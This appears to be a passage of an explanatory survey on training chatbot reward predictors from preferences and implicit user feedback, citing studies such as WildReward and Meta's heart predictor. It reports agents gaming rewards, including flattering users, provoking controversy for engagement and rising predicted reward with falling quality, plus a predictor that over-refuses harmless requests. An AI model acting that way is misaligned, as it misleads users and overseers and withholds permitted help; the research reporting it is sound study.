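In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked 15 judges to rate 500 dialogues for fluency, engagingness and consistency, for a total of 22,500 ratings. The predicted reward correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91.

That is far higher than MILABOT's 0.40, but the test was much easier. The 500 dialogues were five versions of the same 100. One version had only the original replies and another had only random ones. In the other three, trained agents had chosen each reply from 20 candidates, the original and 19 random ones. The dialogues ranged from normal conversation to nonsense, so a predictor that could count the nonsensical replies would do well. The correlations were almost the same for all three qualities, which suggests that the judges were mostly reacting to coherence.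 Averaging over 15 judges also removed much of the disagreement between them, which MILABOT's individual ratings still contained. The test didn't include choices between two coherent replies, which are the choices a developer today usually has to make.

Agents trained on the reward did badly in unfamiliar conversations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards*, Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues (2019) trained agents to pick the original reply from a few candidates. The agents averaged more than 3 points on dialogues from the training set but about −1.3 on new ones, compared with −2.6 for random choice and 7.6 for always picking the original. The reward predictor had worked on new dialogues, with strong correlations on the test set. Noticing that a conversation is full of misplaced replies is probably easier than finding the right reply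 on every turn.

Authorship is another label that takes almost no effort to collect. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues describe a 2017 project in which Jiwei Li and others trained a classifier to tell human dialogues from machine-generated ones, then used its output to reward an agent for fooling it. An agent trained this way learns to resemble the people in the data, including their dull replies, and the reward would penalise it for answering better than they did. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues add that it was unclear whether this reward matched human judgement.

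### Choosing between two replies

Most reward predictors for language models now learn from preference pairs, in which a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit easily into a mathematical model of choice. They also avoid some of the trouble that MILABOT had with scores. Two people who like a reply equally may score it 3 and 4, and a user in a bad mood may score everything lower, but a bad mood affects both replies in a pair and doesn't necessarily change which one the user prefers.

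The usual model of choice is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the predictor gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the man asks whether he should phone his former colleague. Reply A suggests what he might say on the phone and scores 1.5, and reply B lists the benefits of friendship and scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that he prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73.

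In training, the penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the predictor assigned to the person's choice. The table shows how the penalty changes with the gap between the preferred reply's score and the other's.

| Score gap in favour of the preferred reply | Probability given to the actual choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
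| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the total penalty. The predictor is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. Training doesn't require defining what a particular score, such as 1.5, means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

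The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score would leave them unchanged. This shift does no harm when an agent compares replies to one message, but it matters when a developer adds up rewards over a conversation, because a 25-turn chat would gain 25 points and a one-turn chat only 1. The original and shifted scores fit the preference pairs equally well, so we can't tell from the pairs whether a long talk or a short one served the lonely man better.

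*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out other simplifications in the formula: it doesn't allow ties, it reduces all qualities to one number, and it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The formula also treats disagreement as a weak preference. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, even if everyone in both groups feels strongly.

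Someone still has to judge the pairs, but users can do this while they chat. In Community, one of the data sets discussed below, users saw four replies on each of 45,800 turns, which gave 137,000 pairs. But each pair contains very little information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward a confident reply that is wrong, and the label doesn't show the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that because a label records which reply won but not why, the predictor has to infer the reason from patterns across many pairs. It tends to pick up surface features, such as politeness and detail. In mathematics, for instance, it may reward a solution for being detailed because it can't check whether the answer is correct.

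### What the predictor picks up from the pairs

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested for memorisation by training the same small predictor 25 times on different samples of the data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the samples and missing from the other 5. For each pair, they compared the average probability the predictor gave to the right choice when the pair was in its training data with the average when it wasn't. If a pair gets 0.9 when included and 0.4 when left out, the predictor has memorised that pair and has no general rule that covers it.

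The data came from PRISM and Community, two collections of real conversations in which users judged the replies. In PRISM, several of 21 language models replied to an opening message, while in Community the same model wrote all the replies on a turn.

Verhoeven and colleagues found the most memorisation on pairs where users had a strong preference. Ideally, a predictor would learn general rules for these easy pairs and memorise only the hard exceptions. Memorising an easy pair can still lower the penalty, because widening the gap on an already correct pair from 1 to 3 cuts the penalty from 0.31 to 0.05 without changing the verdict. In PRISM, the training formula also used preference strength, which could itself explain the effect, but the effect also appeared in Community, where the formula did not use it.

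The predictors also learned facts about how the researchers built the data. In PRISM, the most important feature apart from the strength of the preference was which language model wrote the reply. Users liked some models better than others, so recognising a model's style helped on these pairs. It would not help much in training an agent, where all the replies come from one model.

On pairs outside their training data, the predictors gave higher scores to longer, more complex replies and to replies that did what the user asked. They had to memorise cases in which users preferred a short reply or a refusal. Some of the most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM had a winning reply of a single word. If the best answer to the man's question about his colleague is "Yes, ring him tonight", such a predictor may score five paragraphs about friendship higher.

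The main experiments used a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but a reduced version with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are also correlational, so they show which features go with memorisation but not what happens inside the predictor.

More data of the same kind might not remove these habits, because the surface cues do predict which reply people chose. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) proposes changing the weight of each pair. The method estimates how giving a pair more weight would change the predictor's errors on a separate test, works out weights that should reduce the predictor's dependence on surface cues, and retrains the predictor on the reweighted pairs.

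### Predictors that write out their reasoning

A newer kind of predictor, the generative reward model, is a language model that reads the user's message and both replies, often writes an analysis, and then picks the better reply instead of outputting a score. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative predictor and a scoring predictor from the same language model and the same preferences, but also trained the generative one on people's written explanations. The generative predictor was clearly better at picking the preferred reply.

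Most of that advantage disappeared when they used the predictors to train an agent. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, but the predictors give verdicts such as "A is better". Researchers usually get a number by having the predictor compare the agent's reply (A) with a reference reply (B) and using the probability it assigns to the word "A". But when the predictor reasons before giving its verdict, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it barely reflects how much better the reply is. Wang and colleagues therefore counted wins. The agent writes several replies to the same message, the predictor compares them with each other, and each reply's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. With four replies and consistent verdicts, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

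On AlpacaEval 2, an agent trained with the ordinary scoring predictor scored 33.2%. Agents trained with the generative predictor scored 35.8% using probabilities and 38.7% using win counts. Comparing each reply with a fixed set of others, and taking a majority vote over eight verdicts for each comparison, raised the score to 41.3%. This method requires many extra comparisons, each with its own written analysis.

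Written reasoning also lets researchers check whether a predictor chose the right reply for a good reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply offers sympathy and some tips, and the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The predictor correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the bulleted list is easy to scan. This verdict would still receive a full score in training. An agent trained with such a predictor could learn to write bulleted lists without offering sympathy.

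Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens by having Gemini 3 Pro compare predictors' reasons with reference reasons. The table gives the results as percentages for HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written explanations.

| Predictor | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, a specialised reward predictor | 74.7 | 59.0 |
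| Qwen3-14B, a general language model | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 |

RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B are almost equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. But when Lai and colleagues used each to train an agent, the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its predicted reward kept rising. The two predictors differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that RRM-32B's wrong reasons caused the decline. Gemini also helped write the reference reasons, which may favour predictors whose reasons resemble Gemini's.

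In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each person's explanation for their preference into separate points and counted how many appeared among the model's five main reasons. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred reply about equally often, but o3-mini matched only about half as many of the human points. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both models chose the right reply, but o3 checked the lengths, whereas o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters".

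The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the reasons people gave. A model may have good reasons that the person did not list, so a mismatch doesn't prove its judgement wrong. A stated reason may also differ from what produced the verdict. Still, training on verdicts alone lowered the match, and rewarding the predictor for both verdicts and reasons produced a 37% match, compared with 25% for verdict-only training. An agent trained with the resulting predictor also did 7% better on creative writing. This approach requires judges to explain their choices, but the researchers argue that this adds little work because good annotation projects already ask for explanations to make judges more careful.

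## Training a reward predictor on what users do

A chat agent has to please its users, who often show whether it has done so by correcting it, thanking it or leaving. Paid judges are expensive and have to guess what the user wanted. Implicit feedback from users costs little to collect because it is already in the developer's records, and it comes from far more people than a developer could hire.

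The drawback is that users rarely mean these reactions as verdicts on a reply, so each one has more than one possible meaning.

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | The conversation is enjoyable | The agent still hasn't answered the question |
| Writes cheerfully | The reply helped | The agent avoided an upsetting subject |
| Corrects the agent | The reply was wrong | The user has a personal preference |
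| Says thanks | The problem is solved | The agent agreed to something it should have refused |
| Copies the reply | The text is useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Goes silent | The user has what they need | The user has given up |

User feedback often has less obvious meanings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS users were comparing chatbots. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the agent for answering requests it should have refused.

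Corrections often express personal taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Long conversations can be a sign of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The romantic messages may not have prolonged the chats, but a predictor trained on conversation length could still learn to favour them.

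### Rewards from single cues

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, looked for cues that matched users' votes. People chatted online with a range of dialogue models and could vote individual replies up or down. From 45,179 exchanges, the researchers calculated 30 possible rewards, such as whether the user laughed, how positive the user's words were, and whether the agent repeated itself. They kept the rewards that tended to be higher for upvoted replies, and conversation length was not one of them.

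They then trained separate agents on individual cues, using only the recorded conversations. A penalty kept each agent's language close to that of an ordinary language model. Without the penalty, an agent rewarded for asking questions produced only questions, and many of them made no sense.

New users rated each agent on five qualities, for up to 35 points in total. The agent trained to avoid repetition scored 15.5, the one trained on votes 14.5, the one trained on users' sentiment 14.4, and the one trained on laughter 14.3. With margins of error of about two points, these scores are too close to rank. None beat the starting model, which had scored 16.0 without this training. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the agents had too little data and settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards. Even when encouraged, people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal,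 whereas a program can measure sentiment in every message.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, had far more data and did use conversation length. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. If the lonely man closes the app to phone his former colleague, the reply that persuaded him gets that 0.

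The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and a predictor trained on such labels chose which one to send. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased user retention by more than 30%. Both results measure engagement rather than benefit to the user.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) checked what else changes when a chatbot optimises for such cues. They trained predictors on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot, and used each predictor to pick the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's original ones, and a language model labelled the replies' faults. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

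| What the predictor rewarded | Lead over original replies (points) | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original replies) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| User answers with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words, positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

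Rewarding any answer from the user produced the most controversial replies, perhaps because provoking people is a good way to get a response. Crowd workers preferred the agent by the largest margin when it was rewarded for long answers from users, even though more of its replies were unfriendly, so a preference test alone would have missed the problem. Rewarding joy in users' answers made replies less controversial and less unfriendly, but Pang and colleagues warn that an agent that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Such a reward would favour steering the lonely man away from talking about his daughter's departure.

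In *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), a robot in a public place tried out different speaking speeds and amounts of detail, and the choice of cue changed how it talked. When the reward was the user's rating, it settled on a normal speed. When the reward was a conversation that ended cleanly, it also learned to be concise. When the reward was a conversation of at least two turns, it favoured two styles, slow and concise or fast and detailed.

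Combining cues can limit the harm from any one of them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated conversations for Ash, a mental health chatbot. Its predictor estimates 39 things a user might do next, from voicing an insight to returning within days, and the reward is a weighted sum of these estimates. Rewarding only longer user messages increased the share of messages showing distress by 2.4 percentage points, and the extra text was rumination rather than engagement. Rewarding only agreement achieved 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted return visits, but the chatbot did this by flattering users. Simulated users wrote less, and showed fewer signs of distress because they revealed less.

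Among the rewards tested, only the one combining 26 of the signals increased positive emotion and appreciation without a detectable change in distress. Return visits alone made a poor reward because they happen so long after a reply that the predictor gave nearly the same estimate for every candidate reply.

Meta's developers tried predicting user behaviour, such as heart reactions, for their social chatbots. But *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behavioural data remained noisy after extensive filtering, so the developers kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward.

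### WildReward

WildReward is a reward predictor trained on what users write next. To train it, *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer from each follow-up message in WildChat how satisfied the user was with the previous reply. In a first sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

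For the full data set, the language model used five levels. The examples come from its instructions.

| Level | Example of the user's next message | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Removed |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
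| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The language model was supposed to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence of the user's opinion. But if a message was unclear, the model could judge the quality of the reply, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some labels may therefore record the language model's opinion instead of the user's.

Peng and colleagues also kept only conversations in English or Chinese, and removed requests that needed images, web searches or outside documents. They dropped requests with more than 20 turns of history, requests of fewer than five words and replies of fewer than ten. These rules remove much of what makes chat different from answering questions. They would exclude the end of a 25-turn talk with the lonely man, and the reply "Yes, ring him tonight" could never earn a good label because it is too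 short.

Peng and colleagues then changed the labels in two further steps. First, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and was similar in meaning. This added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%, so about 55,000 of the final 186,000 labels must be positive. That is roughly three in ten, whereas in the first sample only one in eighteen of the messages that expressed an opinion was positive. Many of the positive labels therefore probably rest on indirect evidence. Second, they looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels.

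#### From four labels to one score

The labels have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Explicit satisfaction is better than positive engagement, but nobody can say by how much. WildReward therefore learns through ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels without assuming that they are evenly spaced. For each reply, the predictor estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The training penalty is

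L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃)

where pₖ is the probability the predictor gave to the correct answer to "is the label above k?"

Suppose the agent suggests a way to start the phone call, and the predictor gives the three probabilities as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If the man's next message gets a label of 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no. The predictor gave these answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so the penalty is 0.69. If he rejects the suggestion and his message gets a label of 1, the correct answers are all no. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, so the penalty is 3.73. A label of 2 would give a penalty of 1.53, so the penalty grows as the label moves further from the prediction.

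To score a reply, WildReward adds the three probabilities to 1:

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

For this reply, R = 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8, which is the predictor's expected label. The formula spaces the labels equally, which the training penalty avoided, so moving from rejection to correction adds as much to R as moving from correction to positive engagement.

Unlike scores learned from preference pairs, WildReward's scores have a fixed scale, so a developer can compare replies to different messages. In a test by Peng and colleagues, WildReward was clearly better than predictors trained on pairs at scoring replies that users had liked above ones they had disliked, across different conversations. But every reply gets at least 1, so adding up the scores would still favour longer chats.

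#### What WildReward learned

The table compares the larger WildReward model (8 billion parameters) with two predictors trained on preference pairs. The numbers are percentages of correct choices. RM-Bench Hard tests whether a predictor can ignore length and style and choose the accurate reply. PPE has one set of human preferences and another of questions with known answers.

| Predictor | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness |
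|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | **69.7** | 62.5 | **65.6** |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 49.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | **95.1** | 54.0 | **64.2** | 64.4 |

WildReward is best at resisting attractive presentation, where predictors trained on pairs were weak. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The older predictors were also built on older language models, which may explain part of the gap. WildReward came fifth of the nine models of its size or larger at predicting which reply people prefer, so learning from users' reactions gave it no special advantage on that task.

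Drawing on many users did help. With the number of examples held constant, predictors trained on ten times as many different people did better.

The 572 corrected labels make up only 0.3% of the data, but they greatly changed the predictor's behaviour. The table shows results for the smaller WildReward model.

| Training data | Prefers refusing a sensitive request (%) | Prefers answering a harmless request (%) |
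|---|---|---|
| With corrected refusal labels | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without them | 28.5 | 97.0 |

Without the corrections, the predictor learned from angry users that refusing is bad. With them, it became much safer, but it preferred a refusal for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. So few labels can have this much effect because refusals are rare, making up fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies that Liu and colleagues sampled. On ordinary chat, the predictor's accuracy was 79.3% with the corrections and 80.0% without them. Since errors in rare but important cases hardly affect the average score, a developer who relies on users' reactions needs to check those cases separately.

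Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train an agent. The agent wrote eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts, WildReward scored them, and training made the agent more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write replies like the lowest. The agent's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.1 to 41.3, compared with 37.9 when a predictor trained on pairs chose the replies. When all the replies were written before training began, the score rose only to 33.8, probably because the agent soon stopped writing replies like those.

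### Users who don't react

WildReward removes neutral messages, so it learns only from people who show an opinion. A developer who trains on clicks or copying faces a harder version of this problem, because doing nothing can mean either dislike or indifference to the button. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a reaction as a product:

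Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply, T is 1 if the user is inclined to react, and Y is 1 only if both are 1. The developer sees Y but not Y* or T.

Suppose 1,000 people ask factual questions and another 1,000 just want to chat. In the first group, 60% like the reply, and half of the group are inclined to copy replies they like. In the second group, 80% like the reply, but only 5% of the group are inclined to copy. If liking a reply and being inclined to copy are independent within each group, the people divide as follows.

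| | Factual questions | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|
| Like the reply and copy it | 300 | 40 |
| Like it but never copy | 300 | 760 |
| Dislike it but would copy a good reply | 200 | 10 |
| Dislike it and never copy | 200 | 190 |

A predictor that treats every uncopied reply as bad learns a success rate of 30% for factual answers and 4% for chat, although the people who came to chat were happier. Assuming that a constant share of uncopied replies were good doesn't fix this, because the true share is 43% (300 of 700) for factual answers and 79% (760 of 960) for chat.

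If the developer knew how inclined each group was to copy, the correction would be easy: 300 / 0.5 = 600 and 40 / 0.05 = 800. The method of Wang and colleagues, ImplicitRM, estimates the inclination for each reply with a second model. If p is the estimated chance that the user liked an uncopied reply and t is the estimated chance that the user was inclined to react, the probability that the user liked it but never copies is

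p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For the chat group, this is 0.8 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.04) = 0.79, which matches the table. Training alternates between estimating these probabilities and using them to improve both models.

The copying rate determines only the product of p and t. A rate of 4% could mean that 80% liked the reply and 5% were inclined to copy, or that 5% liked it and 80% were inclined to copy. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will find the correct probabilities.

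ImplicitRM was tested on three data sets with explicit ratings, with most of the ratings hidden to imitate users who don't react. It explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ratings, while a predictor that treated every missing reaction as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55%. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted.

The researchers simulated who would react, so these results don't show how well the method handles real users. ImplicitRM also assumes that every reaction signals approval, and the praise for replies that should have been refusals shows that this assumption can be wrong.

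### Is the feedback good enough to train on?

Liu and colleagues doubt that user feedback is a reliable training signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had proposed training models to write more replies like those that users praised and fewer like those they complained about. Liu and colleagues tried this with two small language models and got mixed results. After training on feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a test made of difficult real requests, while Mistral-7B improved.

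The researchers then tried to use what the complaints said. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, using either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. They trained the small models on each set of rewrites. The table gives results for WildChat. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short questions.

| Rewrites used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
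|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the request alone | 6.38 | **27.97** | 5.77 | **51.66** |
| With the complaint | **6.86** | 23.38 | **6.32** | 31.80 |

Including the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the difficult ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

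Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers compare the rewrites. They planted errors in good answers to questions about programming, mathematics and logic, for example by changing the library that the code imports. A model then rewrote each answer to try to improve it, with or without feedback explaining the error. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints that should apply to every user. A language model that could read the feedback checked whether each rewrite had fixed the problem.

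A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two rewrites without seeing the feedback. The last column shows how often it chose the rewrite made with feedback when only that rewrite had fixed the problem.

| Problem and model doing the rewriting | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) | Judge chose correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 54.6 |
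| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 34 |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 54 |

Feedback always helped, but the judge often missed the improvement. When little else differed, it preferred the original answer to the damaged one at least 96.6% of the time, so it could recognise the planted errors. But two rewrites differ in many ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have distracted the judge. Judges also did worse on errors that a similar model could not find unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's rewrites, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without help and 72.2% on errors it could fix only with feedback.

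This is strong evidence that comparisons by language models can undervalue feedback, at least for planted errors. The evidence from real complaints is weaker, because the language model that judged whether a problem was fixed often disagreed with human annotators. Their agreement (κ, as in PARADISE) was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only rewriting, though they expect the results to carry over to training. The undervaluing also can't be due only to the judge not seeing the complaint. When Liu and colleagues included the complaints from LMSYS in a reward model's input, it gave higher scores to the rewrites that used them only 48% of the time, up from 19% without them.

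This objection applies less to WildReward's benchmark results, because in most of those tests the right choice was set in advance, not judged by a language model. The results show that filtered feedback can train a predictor to recognise accurate answers. The dispute provides less evidence about personal wishes, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded complaints that applied to only one user, and Peng and colleagues removed them from their test of scores across conversations. If the lonely man says he wanted company and not advice, his complaint would probably be left out.

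## Testing whether the predicted reward tracks real users

A predictor that picks the right reply on a benchmark may still be wrong about how users will react to a new model. Developers can check for this with four tests.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separation: on new data, do liked replies score higher than others? | The scores contain information about users' reactions | Whether that information comes from the reply or from the kind of conversation |
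| Calibration: of the replies that score 0.02, do 2% get the reaction? | The scores work as probabilities | Whether the predictor can tell replies apart |
| Surface independence: are the scores unrelated to features such as length? | An agent gains little by changing that feature | Whether it could gain by changing another one |
| Forecasting: do a new model's average scores match what its users do? | The scores can rank models before release | Whether the reaction is worth having |

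Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the scores separate liked replies from others. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen liked reply scores higher than a randomly chosen other reply. Suppose two liked replies score 0.6 and 0.3, and three others score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The liked reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

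AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score from a calibrated predictor leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes the scores too low. Conversely, if 0.1% of replies get a heart, a predictor that gives every reply a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random scoring.

The choice of test data can change the result. Nie and colleagues trained a preference predictor for Meta's social chatbot on data up to September 2024. It picked the reply that annotators had preferred while chatting 61% of the time on data from that period, but only 50 to 51% on the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. Noisy labels can also hide progress. When a single annotator's choice served as the right answer, training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

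### A predictor of hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies all four tests to a predictor and then trains an agent on it. Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. The researchers chose the heart because they wanted a reaction that was clearly positive, common enough to train on, and linked to longer-term satisfaction.

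To check the last of these, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of replies with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down. Hearts had the strongest link, though it was still weak. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would make that 41.9%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who like giving hearts may be more likely to return anyway.

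About 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a million randomly chosen replies would include only about 1,000 with hearts. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. The predictor, an 8-billion-parameter language model, took up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the reply as input, and estimated the probability that the reply would get a heart.

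Raising the share of hearts also raises the predictor's estimates. To convert a raw score to a real probability, one multiplies its odds by the ratio of the real odds of a heart to the odds in the training data:

real odds = raw odds × (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.1 / 0.9) = raw odds × 0.009

A raw score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the real odds are 0.009 and the real probability is about 0.9%. The table applies the formula to other scores, assuming the predictor is well calibrated on its training data.

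| Raw score | Real probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 0.50 | 0.89% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The conversion keeps replies in the same order, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change which model has the higher average. Suppose every reply from model A scores 0.10, while 95% of model B's replies score 0.02 and the other 5% score 0.90. A has the higher average raw score (0.10 against 0.064), but B would get almost four times as many hearts (0.39% against 0.10%). Han and colleagues report average scores of 0.02 to 0.03 for models whose real heart rate was about 0.001, so they evidently averaged raw scores.

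### How the heart predictor did

On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.85. It separates replies with and without hearts well, but it can't reliably predict which individual replies will get one. Suppose the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets a threshold that flags half the replies with hearts. Among a million replies, the predictor would flag 500 of the 1,000 with hearts and about 71,000 without. Only 0.7% of the flagged replies would have a heart, though that is seven times the rate among all replies.

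AUROC also compares replies from different conversations, so a predictor can score well by recognising the conversations in which people give hearts. Nie and colleagues found this problem in their own predictors of user reactions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image requests, and the predictors learned to detect the type of request instead of judging the reply. The predictors also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier. An agent can't change the type of request or the user's earlier satisfaction when it writes its next reply.

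Han and colleagues tested whether a predictor trained on separate conversations can rank replies to the same message. They took a public set of preference pairs, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A predictor trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on whole pairs. But because the replies were chosen at random, a 1 and a 0 were equally likely in every conversation, so the predictor could not gain anything by recognising the type of conversation. Recognising the type of conversation can help predict real hearts, so the experiment leaves out the main difficulty.

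The correlation between the predictor's scores and reply length was only 0.10. The researchers say only that the calibration curves looked reasonable.

For the forecasting test, Han and colleagues took ten earlier models that Meta had already compared in live tests. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the predictor scored the answers. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in the live tests. This is a strong relationship, but with only ten models its exact strength is uncertain (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99). None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, provided it also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

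### Training for hearts

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
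| Change in predicted score | – | +18% | +33% |
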